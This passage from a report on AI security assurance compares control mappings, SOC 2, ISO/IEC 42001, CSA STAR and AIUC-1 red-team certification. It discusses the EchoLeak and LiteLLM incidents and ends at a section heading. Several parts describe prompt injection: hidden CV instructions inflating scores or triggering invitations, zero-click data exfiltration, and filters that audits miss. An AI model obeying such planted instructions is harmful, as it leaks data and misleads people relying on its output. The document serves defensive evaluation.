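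The AIS-15 row links the control to SP 800-53's general controls on software development, which include developer testing. A second mapping might reasonably link the developer-testing control to a rule about testing a website under heavy traffic. Combining the two mappings would then make a load test appear relevant to prompt injection. The average of 74.4 per cent does not reveal this problem, which a reader can find only by comparing each explanation with the text of the control.

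The versions need checking too. Open Security Architecture lists input validation as AIS-08, but version 1.1 of the matrix lists it as AIS-09. A chain of mappings that matches codes without checking versions would start from the wrong control, as with OWASP's renumbered risks.

### The OWASP crosswalk

OWASP's crosswalk of 1 September 2026 links risks to controls, whereas CSA's mappings compare requirements with requirements. The crosswalk covers 51 vulnerabilities, taken from four source lists on language models, agents and data security. Its 25 frameworks include MITRE's ATLAS, the EU AI Act, and documents from NIST and ISO. Comparing every vulnerability with every framework would mean checking 1,275 combinations, so a ready-made table saves a team a lot of searching.

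OWASP writes that the linked controls "address" the risks. A link means only that a framework contains a control relevant to the vulnerability. It does not show that the reader's organisation has implemented the control or that the control stops attacks. Set relationships, such as those in the Secure Controls Framework's mapping, describe these links poorly, and "supports" is a better term.

The links become less reliable when software turns them into a score. In spring 2026, when it included 41 vulnerabilities and 20 frameworks, emmanuelgjr's *GenAI Security Crosswalk* offered a web tool that scores an organisation's coverage "in 60 seconds". The user selects the frameworks the organisation implements, and the tool shows the gaps. The score depends on two links, one from the organisation to a framework and one from the framework to a risk, and the user reports the first without having to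 prove it. If the recruitment team selected a framework but had never applied its control against injection, the tool could still count that risk as covered. Users can also upload results from other tools to validate the score, and these would be better evidence if they came from tests of the control.

### What the mappings save

In *Methodology for the Mapping of the Cloud Controls Matrix*, Chin (2018) gives "compliance fatigue", the burden of answering many overlapping standards, as the reason for CSA's mappings. One customer may ask about ISO/IEC 42001, another about NIST's framework and a third about the matrix, but much of the evidence will be the same. With a good mapping, a team can collect evidence once, such as a record of who has access to the applicant database, and use it in all three answers.

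By CSA's figures, an organisation that already meets ISO/IEC 42001 can concentrate on the 102 of the matrix's 247 controls that have a partial or full gap. One that meets BSI AIC4 has only 37 such controls. Either organisation still has to confirm that its existing evidence for the remaining controls covers the same system. A certificate for a firm's payroll software would not help with the recruitment assistant, even on a control with no gap.

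The saving also depends on how much the mapping explains. Scarfone and colleagues estimate that a link with no explanation saves only "a little time", since people still have to read both documents to learn how the items are related. They advise mappers to record the reason for each link and to have other experts review a sample before continuing. They also suggest examining each pair in the opposite direction, which can reveal missed links.

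If the recruitment firm held certificates for both AIUC-1 and ISO 27001, it could look for most of the 97 deliberately excluded controls in its ISO 27001 evidence. Its developers could then focus on the seven AI-specific gaps, starting with AIS-15.

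## Audits and certificates: SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and the STAR registry

The recruitment firm may learn from a mapping that it already has evidence for a control, but a client may want an outsider to check that evidence. Suppose the firm selects candidates for other employers, and one of these clients asks how it protects applicants' data. The firm could send its inventory, answer a questionnaire, or pay for a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. All four could cover the same document check and log of tool calls, but the client would learn different things from each, depending on who judged these controls, against what criteria and on what evidence.

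### Who does the judging

ISO/IEC 17000, a vocabulary standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), classifies assessments by the assessor's relationship to the thing assessed. In a first-party assessment, an organisation assesses its own product or service. A second-party assessor has an interest as a user, like a client that sends its own security staff to inspect the recruitment firm. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. The recruitment team's inventory and Microsoft's mappings of its toolkit are both first-party assessments.

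An audit can be first-, second- or third-party. Many companies employ internal auditors, so a client can't tell from the word "audited" how independent the auditor was. Certification always comes from a third party, which formally states that something meets specified requirements. In accreditation, an accreditation body confirms that the certifier is competent and impartial.

Mastermind, a certification body accredited by the International Accreditation Service, issued the certificate for Microsoft's office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Bell's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (2025). Microsoft had also hired the consultancy EY to assess Copilot against the standard and help improve its practices. Keeping advice separate from certification matters because an adviser who helped design a control has a reason to approve it.

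### How an assessor gathers evidence

NIST's SP 800-53A, the companion to its SP 800-53 catalogue, gives three methods for assessing a control. An assessor can examine evidence such as policies, settings and logs; interview the people involved; or test the control by exercising it under specified conditions and comparing the actual result with the expected one.

For the recruitment assistant's document check, the assessor could examine the exported guardrail settings to see whether the check blocks CVs or only flags them. An interview might reveal that recruiters copy the text of blocked CVs into the chat by hand, which the assessor could not learn from the settings. The assessor could also test the check by submitting CVs with hidden instructions and counting how many get through.

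A "test" can be less thorough than the word suggests. SP 800-53A lets an assessor choose how deep and how broad a test should be, so a single CV containing a well-known phrase could qualify. Accountants use the word even more loosely. In a SOC 2 examination, "tests of controls" include reading records and observing staff, so an auditor may have "tested" a filter by looking at its settings.

Auditors also rely on samples, because they can rarely check every record. Suppose the firm requires a second developer to approve each change to the guardrail settings, but one change in twenty went through without approval. A random sample of 25 changes would miss all the unapproved ones about 28 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 25). A sample of 60 would miss them all just under 5 per cent of the time.

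This reasoning works for routine events such as approvals, where the sample resembles the rest, but it works badly for prompt injection. A sample of last year's CVs may contain no hidden instructions, and an attacker looks for an attack that succeeds rather than picking one at random. Finding no failures in a sample of ordinary CVs therefore gives almost no evidence of how the check would handle a carefully written injection.

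Because of such limits, auditors offer "reasonable assurance", which means a high level of confidence but not certainty. In a SOC 2 audit, the auditor seeks reasonable assurance before giving an opinion, and the opinion is about whether the controls also give reasonable assurance that the company meets its commitments. A favourable opinion can therefore be sound even if a control later fails.

### SOC 2 reports

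The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) created SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) for companies that provide services to others. An independent accountant examines a company's controls relevant to one or more of five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The accountant then issues an opinion, not a certificate, although companies often call themselves "SOC 2 certified".

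SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses the company's description of its system and the design of its controls on a particular date. AccountingTools' *The difference between SOC Type 1 and Type 2 reports* explains that a Type 2 report adds an opinion on how the controls operated during an audit period. This period usually lasts 6 to 18 months, according to *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* by the accounting firm Wolf & Company.

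The period a report covers matters when someone can switch a control off. Suppose the recruitment team disabled its document check for three weeks in May because it was blocking honest applicants. A settings export from September would show the check running, and a Type 1 report dated September could describe the control without mentioning May. An auditor preparing a Type 2 report for the whole year could find the lapse if the check was among the audited controls and the sample included those weeks.

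According to the US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a Type 2 report has three parts:

- the description of the system
- a written assertion by the company's managers that the description is accurate and that the controls were suitably designed and operated effectively
- the auditor's opinion on the same matters, with the tests and their results

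The company supplies the first two parts of a SOC 2 report. The description works as a control inventory, but unlike with most inventories, the AICPA has published criteria for it, so the auditor can object if the company leaves out something the criteria require.

The third part is the most useful to the client because it shows whether and how the auditor tested the document check. If the report lists no test of that check, a favourable opinion is not direct evidence that it works.

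Suppose the firm designed the check to run on every CV and block whatever Microsoft's Prompt Shields classifier flags. If the check did that all year, the auditor could conclude that it "operated effectively", even if the classifier missed most paraphrased instructions. The auditor also has to consider whether the design was suitable, but AICPA's criteria set no minimum detection rate for a filter.

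The criteria refer to the company's own "service commitments and system requirements", so two companies with equally favourable audit opinions may have promised different things. If the recruitment firm promises to keep data confidential but not to protect the integrity of its rankings, its auditor has little reason to check whether a CV can raise its own score.

The company may also leave a supplier's controls out of the examination, which accountants call the carve-out method. Under the inclusive method, the description covers those controls too. The recruitment assistant uses Microsoft's Foundry platform, so a carve-out could limit the report to the firm's own settings. A client who wanted evidence about how Microsoft runs the classifier would then need a separate report from Microsoft.

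The AICPA restricts SOC 2 reports to readers who know enough about the system, its risks and its links with other organisations. Other people can see a "SOC 2" badge on a website, but the badge doesn't include the system description, the test results or the exceptions. The Journal of Accountancy notes that a report helps qualified readers assess risk, but the customer is still responsible for that risk.

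### ISO/IEC 42001 and its Statement of Applicability

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to run an AI management system. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* describes this as a set of connected elements for establishing policies, objectives and processes for developing, providing or using AI responsibly. The recruitment firm's system might include a policy on automated scoring, a procedure for assessing risks to applicants, and a rule about who can approve a new model.

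ISO/IEC 42001 requires each organisation to decide which controls its risks call for and to compare them with a reference list in Annex A, so that it doesn't overlook any. The organisation records the outcome in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding controls.

That statement is a control inventory. The recruitment team could list its log of tool calls under the Annex A control on event logs and add the document check as a control of its own. Unlike the team's original inventory, the statement must justify the controls it leaves out. When a control is missing from an ordinary inventory, the reader can't tell whether the team decided against it or overlooked it.

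The firm writes the statement, then the auditor examines it. The auditor can compare it with the firm's risk assessment, question an exclusion, and ask for records showing that the listed controls operate. If the firm excluded the control on event logs because "the assistant doesn't take important decisions", the auditor could point to the invitations the assistant sends.

Microsoft has published a similar document about Copilot. *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001* (Vaiti, 2025) reports that the company matched every Annex A control to its existing practices and explained how they meet each requirement. Customers can read Microsoft's reasons rather than just a label, but Microsoft wrote the explanations itself.

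A first certification audit normally has two stages. The auditor reviews documents and readiness, then assesses the management system in use. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit each year. Auditors record a failure to meet a requirement as a non-conformity.

Every certificate also has a stated scope, which may cover only some of a company's products. In its overview, Microsoft tells customers who want their own use of Copilot certified that they can use its certificate as supporting material but must have an assessor evaluate their own controls and implementation. By the same reasoning, the recruitment firm could not treat a supplier's certificate as its own.

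### STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) also runs STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk), a public registry of security assessments. For AI services, STAR uses the AI Controls Matrix. Providers complete the AI-CAIQ, a questionnaire with 320 questions in version 1.1. Their answers record how a service implements each control in the matrix, according to CSA's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*.

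At STAR Level 1, the provider submits its own answers without a third-party audit. It can also submit them to Valid-AI-ted, the Cloud Security Alliance's automated scoring system, to earn a badge. The Alliance says the badge means the self-assessment meets its benchmarks for qualities such as completeness. The software assesses the answers and doesn't run attacks against the AI service they describe.

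When asked how it separates instructions from data, the recruitment firm might answer, "We place a border string before and after every CV and tell the model to treat the text between them as data." This answer is complete, clear and possibly true, and it could earn a good score even though an applicant's hidden instruction would still get through.

Level 2 involves a third party, but its requirements have changed. *Announcing the AI Controls Matrix and ISO/IEC 42001 Mapping* (Reavis, August 2025) called the planned designation "provisional". When CSA launched it that November, a provider needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed AI-CAIQ and a Valid-AI-ted score (Cloud Security Alliance, *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*). An outside auditor had assessed the management system, but software had assessed the AI-CAIQ answers about individual controls, so meeting these requirements did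 not by itself mean that an auditor had checked those answers.

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) now offers four routes to Level 2, based on ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, both standards together, or SOC 2. Its *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes the ISO/IEC 42001 route as showing that the extra controls from the matrix are "implemented and assessed". *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*, from the audit firm Linford & Company, describes Level 2 as an assessment by a CSA-authorised third party. A client should therefore ask when a provider obtained Level 2, by which route, and whether the auditor examined evidence for the questionnaire answers.

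Even the Level 1 answers have some value because they are published. Anyone, including competitors and former employees, can compare a registry entry with how the product behaves, whereas a private spreadsheet goes to one customer. Providers can also display certificates from other programmes, such as AIUC-1, on their registry listings.

### The documents compared

The table lists the formal differences. STAR for AI Level 1 is also a self-assessment, but its questions are fixed and its result is public.

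| Document | Who judges | Criteria | Evidence | Period | Final statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control inventory | The organisation | A risk catalogue and the team's own rule for labels | Whatever the team files | Date of the last update | A list of controls, often with labels |
| Self-assessment | The organisation | Its own choice or a customer's questions | Its own review | Date of the answers | Answers, a grade or a list of gaps |
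| SOC 2 Type 1 | An independent accountant | AICPA's description and Trust Services Criteria | The description and evidence of design | One date | An opinion on the description and design |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | An independent accountant | The same as for Type 1 | Tests of controls, often on samples | Usually 6 to 18 months | An opinion that also covers operation, with tests and results |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 | Documents, interviews and sampled records | Usually three years, with annual surveillance | A certificate for a management system with a stated scope |
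| STAR for AI Level 1 | The provider | AI Controls Matrix | The provider's own knowledge of its service | Date of the submission | Published answers |
| Level 1 with Valid-AI-ted | The provider, then CSA's software | The matrix, then CSA's benchmarks for answers | The submitted answers | Date of the submission | Published answers and a badge |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | An outside auditor and CSA's software | The standard for the chosen route and the matrix | Audit evidence and scored answers | Depends on the underlying audit | A Level 2 listing and badge |

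None of these documents has to include the number of injection attempts that succeed. The inventory may have a row for "prompt injection", but the team decides what supports the label. The STAR questionnaire covers prompt injection through the matrix control on separating instructions from data, and at Level 1 the provider supplies the answer itself.

SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 involve outside auditors but are much less specific. AICPA published its Trust Services Criteria in 2017 and revised the guidance in 2022, before OWASP published its first list for language-model applications. None of the AICPA criteria is specific to prompt injection, so a SOC 2 report covers it only if the company describes a relevant control or the auditor decides that a general security criterion calls for one. The ISO standard requires the organisation to identify and treat its AI risks, and Annex A includes a control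 on verifying and validating AI systems. An auditor can check that the recruitment firm ran the injection tests it had planned, but the standard does not specify the attacks or an acceptable failure rate.

The documents that address injection most directly can therefore receive the least outside scrutiny. The client could ask the recruitment firm to include the document check in its next SOC 2 description and to agree with its auditor on how to test it. The report would then include the auditor's evidence on that check.

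### EchoLeak and the certificate for Copilot

In June 2025, the AI security company Aim Security published details of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to SecurityWeek, it could expose sensitive information without any action by the user. Microsoft classified it as critical, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, gives it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The security company Field Effect reports that Microsoft fixed its servers in May and that there was no evidence that attackers had used the vulnerability. Customers did not have to do anything.

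The vulnerability and the certificate overlapped:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Aim's researchers report the vulnerability to Microsoft |
| 25 March 2025 | Microsoft announces the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for Copilot and Copilot Chat |
| May 2025 | Microsoft applies the fix |
| 11 June 2025 | The vulnerability becomes public |
| March 2026 | A further audit records no non-conformities |

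*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) gives the January date and classes the flaw as a form of prompt injection. Microsoft therefore announced the certificate while Copilot had a critical vulnerability that researchers had already reported. A customer who took the certificate as evidence that Copilot resisted prompt injection would have been wrong.

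The certificate was for Microsoft's system for managing AI, and its scope included Copilot. That system can meet the standard even when one of the products it governs has a serious flaw. On the public evidence, EchoLeak shows this limit of the certificate rather than a failed audit.

An auditor could still have learned something about the management system from the vulnerability. Microsoft received a report, rated the flaw and fixed it about four months later. To judge whether that was quick enough, the auditor would compare it with the deadlines in Microsoft's own procedures. If Microsoft had no such procedures, or had ignored them without the auditor noticing, that would support the charge of a failed audit. The public accounts contain no evidence of either.

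The later audit covered governance, risk assessment, data management, transparency, human oversight and supplier management. The auditors found no unmet requirements ("non-conformities") in these areas and suggested no improvements, but this is different from finding no vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* calls the audit a recertification, while Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* calls it a surveillance audit, which fits the usual three-year cycle better.

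Collab365 adds that the certificate does not cover any customer's content or permissions. These affect how much damage a flaw like EchoLeak can do, because an assistant can only disclose data that it can reach. A company that had given Copilot access to old, badly protected files was at greater risk than one that had cleaned up such files, even though both used the same certified product.

### LiteLLM and Delve

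LiteLLM makes a gateway that lets developers connect an application to more than 100 AI models. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of its package on PyPI, the public index of Python programs. TechInformed reports that these versions were designed to steal passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them.

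The company traced the attack to Trivy, a compromised security scanner that it used in its release process. It said three weaknesses made the damage worse: several jobs shared one build environment, long-lived release credentials were stored there, and LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a specific version. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) records a clean release on 30 March from a new process with isolated environments. LiteLLM said the attack did not affect its hosted service or its official Docker image, a packaged version of the software.

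At the time, LiteLLM's website described the company as "SOC-2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certified". The supply-chain attack did not involve prompt injection, but it is a useful test of what such claims mean. SOC 2 reports cover change management, according to A-LIGN's *A Guide to SOC 2 Reporting*, and the AICPA's criteria also address supplier management. An auditor who examined LiteLLM's release process could well have asked about stored credentials and outside tools.

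Whether an auditor should have examined that process depends on the system described in the report. If the report covered only the hosted service, the public package may have been outside its scope. If it covered the package too, the auditor may have missed the weaknesses. The controls could also have met the criteria and still failed, since reasonable assurance doesn't rule out failure. LiteLLM's public statements don't establish which of these happened.

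A separate dispute raised doubts about the audit itself. TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report that Delve, a start-up whose software automates audit preparation, had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification work. That same month, an anonymous author, "DeepDelver", who claimed to be a former customer, had accused Delve of misleading hundreds of customers about their compliance. Blasting News' *Scandalo Delve* (2026) reports DeepDelver's allegation that Delve supplied invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place. DeepDelver also alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before any independent review.

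Delve denied this, saying that it does not carry out audits or issue fake reports, that independent licensed auditors write the final opinions, and that customers can choose their own auditor. It said that it provides templates for documenting a company's processes, not ready-made evidence. It later offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system.

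In April, Delve called the accusations a smear campaign based on selected screenshots. It said a cybersecurity company it hired had concluded that they came from a malicious attack, not a genuine whistleblower. According to Blasting News' *Delve si separa da Y Combinator tra le accuse* (2026), Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, apologised to customers and admitted that the company had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standards. Delve and the start-up investor Y Combinator parted ways that month.

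One allegation was that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports in a leaked spreadsheet of drafts contained the same text. Even if the figure is right, shared wording alone is weak evidence of fraud, because small software companies that use the same templates and cloud services will describe many controls in the same way. Identical test results would be more troubling, and conclusions written before the auditor had seen any evidence would defeat the purpose of an audit.

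The published accounts do not establish that this last allegation is true of LiteLLM's reports. If it is, the company's audit failed, regardless of what caused the March attack. On 30 March, LiteLLM said it would seek new SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 assessments with the help of Vanta, another compliance-software company, and was looking for independent auditors. A company might do that because it has found a problem with its old reports or because its customers no longer trust them.

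### What an audit adds to an inventory

The Delve dispute shows how much an audit depends on independence. The AICPA expects accountants who do this work to be independent in fact and in appearance. But the audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. Accreditation and professional discipline only partly counter that. A team grading its own work has a stronger reason to be generous. An outsider who saw "Covered" beside goal hijacking in Microsoft's toolkit mapping would have less to lose than the toolkit's own team by asking whether any adapter called the detector.

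An auditor can also see evidence that a client can't. The recruitment firm has good reasons not to show its access logs, staff records and security settings to every employer that asks, but it can show them to one auditor bound by confidentiality, and all its clients can use the result.

This evidence is especially useful for assessing containment. An auditor can check whether the assistant's account could read only the CVs for the current vacancy, who changed its permissions, and whether a recruiter confirmed each sampled invitation. OWASP emphasises measures of this kind. A SOC 2 Type 2 report could provide good evidence about how far the firm limited the damage from a prompt injection, even if it contained little about how often injections would succeed.

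Audits and certificates also create more accountability than an inventory, where the owner named in a row may answer only to colleagues. In a SOC 2 audit, managers put their assertion in writing, and the accountant who signs the opinion can face professional discipline for careless work. A certification body can suspend or withdraw a certificate.

Repeated audits also make an organisation re-examine its system after changes. Between Copilot's first certificate and the audit of March 2026, Microsoft added models from another supplier, Anthropic, and brought a third system, Copilot Studio, into the certified management system. An inventory could easily have kept its old labels through such changes. A year between audits is still a long time for a language-model application, because developers can rewrite the system prompt or replace the model in an afternoon.

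Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* argues that SOC reports remain valuable when auditors do them properly, and that customers should read them closely. It recommends asking what the report covers, who the auditor was, when they did the testing, what has changed since, and whether the findings are plausible. The recruitment firm's client should also ask whether the auditor tested the document check with attacks or only inspected its settings.

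## AIUC-1: a certificate that includes tests of the agent

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents that requires repeated attacks on the agent as well as an audit of the company's controls. Its publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is a start-up that also offers insurance against failures of the agents it certifies. When AIUC launched in July 2025, its chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that "insurance & standards go hand-in-hand" in giving companies the confidence to adopt AI.

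An AIUC-1 certificate covers a particular AI product, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's system for managing AI. AIUC-1's requirements fall under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls in the January 2026 version, while ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds a certificate, counts 51 requirements. The controls that apply to an agent depend on what it can do.

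### From application to certificate

Schellman, the first audit firm accredited for AIUC-1, describes how AIUC and the auditor divide the work. AIUC first helps the applicant close any gaps, which can mean changing its policies, working practices or software. AIUC then tests the agent in production for prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls, harmful outputs and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Finally, the auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms to the standard.

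Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, says that the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs as well as policies. But AIUC runs the attacks, which are the main thing AIUC-1 adds to a SOC 2 report. Schellman stresses that it assesses but never advises. AIUC does both, so it has some incentive to find that its advice worked.

The applicant has considerable control over the certificate's scope. Security executive Lenny Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent". The applicant therefore decides which agent to certify, and with which tools and data. If the recruitment firm applied and left the invitation tool out of scope, nobody would test whether a hidden line in a CV could trigger an invitation.

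To keep the certificate, a company must undergo quarterly red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and an annual review of its operational, legal and technical controls. Zeltser warns that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer should ask for the latest quarterly results. The buyer might also ask what AIUC does when a certified agent performs badly in a quarterly test.

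### Which requirements call for attacks

AIUC-1 has nine requirements on security. The table describes four of them, based on *Security*, an unofficial summary at aiuc1.pages.dev. The last column gives the evidence an auditor would probably look for.

| Requirement | What it calls for | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|
| B001: Third-party adversarial testing | Quarterly attacks by prompt injection, jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own rules) and data poisoning | Test results |
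| B002: Detect adversarial input | Monitoring for injection patterns, with rules updated each quarter | Detection rules and logs |
| B005: Real-time input filtering | A filter with a confidence threshold for each category of risk | Code and settings |
| B008: Protect model deployment | Stripped-down software environments, vulnerability scans and checks that nobody has altered the model | Settings and scan reports |

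Of these four, only B001 requires someone to attack the agent. A company could meet B005 with a filter whose threshold is so high that it rarely blocks anything, and the filter's settings would still show that it works. The attacks under B001 could expose this weakness if they include some that a better filter would have caught.

Other requirements call for documents about tests that someone else ran. According to Aguardic, a company that sells compliance software, an applicant must collect its model supplier's documentation on tests for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber capabilities. Zeltser says documentation alone can be enough for some controls under safety and society. A single certificate therefore covers some requirements that AIUC has tested by attacking the agent and others for which the auditor has only read documents.

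AIUC does not seem to have published a pass mark for the attacks. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, the summary of a podcast with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, says "you either pass thousands of adversarial scans or you don't". Taken literally, this means an agent must withstand every attack. An agent could do that if the attacks were easy, or if its permissions kept a misled model from doing harm. Otherwise the pass mark must allow some attacks to succeed, and a buyer needs to know how many.

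### 5,835 tests of a voice agent

ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, has published more detail about its tests than most companies do. Its AIUC-1 certificate allows customers to insure the agents. The company reports in its announcement that the agents underwent 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. The test scenarios came from documented failures of AI systems, ranging from hallucinations to prompt injection.

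ElevenLabs says the outcome confirms that its agents are robust. The number of tests that were prompt injections and the number of those that succeeded do not seem to be public.

How much assurance the tests give depends on their results, which are missing. If AIUC spread the tests evenly, each category had about 417. If 417 prompt injections were tried on one agent and none succeeded, a statistician could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.7 per cent of similar attacks would succeed. If AIUC's pass mark allowed 5 per cent of attacks to succeed, another agent could have passed even though 20 of the 417 succeeded. Both agents could advertise the same number of tests. Even the better result would apply only to attacks like the ones that AIUC tried.

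The automation company UiPath received its certificate in March 2026 after an audit by Schellman. Tarre (2026), in *UiPath secures landmark AIUC-1 certification for AI agents*, reports more than 2,000 test scenarios covering data protection, error prevention and resistance to attack. The count for ElevenLabs is nearly three times as high, but the counts do not measure how thoroughly AIUC tested each product, because a tester can produce hundreds of tests by rewording one attack and the two products do different things.

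Repairs made after testing can also affect what a later result means. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, by the makers of a certified customer-service agent, lists technical testing as a separate step before the final audit report. Fixing weaknesses between the two steps makes the product safer, but if the tester then repeats only the attacks that succeeded the first time, a clean result may show only that the developers blocked those attacks. A clean result on new attacks would be better evidence that they had fixed the underlying weakness.

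According to Zeno.FM, the audit report is 100 pages long. A buyer who can obtain it should check the number of injection attempts, their success rate before and after any repairs, and whether any second round of tests used new attacks.

### The crosswalk to OWASP's risks for agents

OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), published on 25 May, links the AIUC-1 standard to the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, the list on which Microsoft marked its toolkit "Covered" in every row. A team can look up a risk such as goal hijacking to find the related AIUC-1 requirements, or look up a requirement it already meets to find the related risks.

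OWASP also identifies eight priority areas where AIUC-1 may need new or expanded requirements. They include verifying agents' identities, containing agents while they run, monitoring the system's architecture, proving where components came from, and restricting the form of data that passes between parts of a system (schema controls).

The containment gap is the most important for prompt injection, because OWASP's main advice is to limit what a misled model can do. An agent with far too many permissions might still pass the tests if its filters happened to catch every attack, but a new attack that got past them could do great damage. CSA's mapping shows a related gap in separating instructions from data.

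AIVSS, a separate OWASP project that scores the severity of vulnerabilities in AI systems, has its own crosswalk to AIUC-1. AIVSS uses a different list of ten agent risks, with names such as "Agent Access Control Violation". An inventory that cites "the OWASP crosswalk" should therefore specify which one.

Suppose one row of a crosswalk links goal hijacking to B001, which requires testing the agent with attacks. The row identifies a relevant requirement for any company, but for a certified company it also leads to the results of attacks on that company's own agent. Microsoft had no such evidence for its "Covered" labels, and a simple injection test could have shown that the toolkit's detector was not connected.

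The tests give much less support to a row that links the same risk to B005, the requirement for a filter. An attack may fail because the filter caught it, the model ignored it, or the agent lacked a tool the attack needed. To measure the filter's contribution, the tester would have to run the same attacks with the filter off and compare the results. Without that comparison, the recruitment team should record a test result once, beside the risk, and not as evidence for every control in the row.

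### AIUC-1 certificates in the STAR registry

On 30 June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that companies that hold the certificate can add an AIUC-1 trustmark to their listings in its STAR registry. Its chief executive, Jim Reavis, said this would help buyers identify providers with independent validation.

The registry makes a certificate easier to find but may reveal little about it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025), for example, covers a company whose software coaches sales staff. Its AIUC-1 entry contains a general description of the standard, the version number "v1.0" and the date 21 July 2025. It does not name the auditor or the version of the agent, and it gives no test results.

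It is unclear whether the date is when Alpharun was certified. It falls two days before Fortune reported AIUC's launch and almost a year before CSA announced the trustmark. Alpharun joined the registry that day, so the date may have nothing to do with the certificate. If it is the certification date, a one-year certificate would have needed renewal by July 2026. A buyer would have to ask Alpharun what the date means.

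### Changing products and a changing standard

A test result applies to the agent as it was when AIUC attacked it. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to be suspicious of a report that refers only to "the agent".

UiPath's certificate covers agents in several products, including its Autopilot assistant, according to TechIntelPro. If the recruitment firm built its assistant on one of these products, AIUC's tests would not have included the firm's system prompt, its database of CVs or its invitation tool.

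AIUC recognises that configuration matters. In comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC recommended that records of AI incidents identify the affected configuration, the other providers it depends on and the outcome of any reassessment. Including the same details in a test report would make the report much easier to apply to a customer's system.

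The standard also changes every quarter. According to Zeno.FM's summary, AIUC updates it this often because the threats change quickly. Frequent changes also make it harder for developers to prepare for a fixed set of attacks. But two companies with an AIUC-1 certificate may have met different requirements. Inconsistent version names make comparison harder, since LatticeFlow uses "2026-01", CSA's mapping uses "Q2 2026" and the Alpharun listing uses "v1.0". AIUC may also have closed some of the gaps that OWASP found in May, so a team should check the crosswalk against the current text.

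### Who gains when an agent passes

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. He compares it with credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. As with SOC 2, applicants also choose their own auditor.

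Some of the companies that AIUC certifies also helped develop the standard. ElevenLabs and Intercom, the company behind Fin, are both technical contributors. CSA, which now displays the certificates in its registry, is another contributor. Praise for AIUC-1 from these contributors is therefore not an outside opinion, although it is normal for companies to help write standards for their own industry because they know the products best.

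AIUC's founders answer the charge of conflicting interests by arguing that insurance makes the company careful, because losses on certified agents would fall directly on it. AIUC also told Reinsurance News that the price and availability of cover depend on the audit results, so safer systems get better terms. This is a serious argument, because an accountant who signs a SOC 2 report does not normally pay if the client later has a data breach.

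The strength of the argument depends on who pays the claims. According to Zeno.FM, the insurance comes through Lloyd's of London, a market in which many insurers take on risks. If other insurers there pay the claims, AIUC may lose their trust and some future business by passing a weak agent, but it loses a customer straight away by failing it. Those insurers then have a stronger interest than AIUC in strict tests, but this helps only if they can see the detailed results and refuse cover.

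LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers of the most advanced models should not choose their own safety auditors. It proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged the risk. AIUC's arrangement offers the same protection only to the extent that a company with its own money at stake checks the tests.

Insurers also learn only about losses that lead to claims. An unnoticed injection that raises an applicant's score leads to no claim, while a leak of salary data could end in a lawsuit, so an insurer has much more reason to require tests for the leak than for the injection.

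## Prompt injection tests: how well the listed defences work

ElevenLabs published the number of tests on its voice agents but not the number of attacks that succeeded. The companies that build the underlying language models do publish success rates in system cards, the documents that report each new model's safety tests. The recruitment team could record such a rate as evidence beside its "partial" label for prompt injection, but it would first have to check what the test measured.

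### Why the risk will remain

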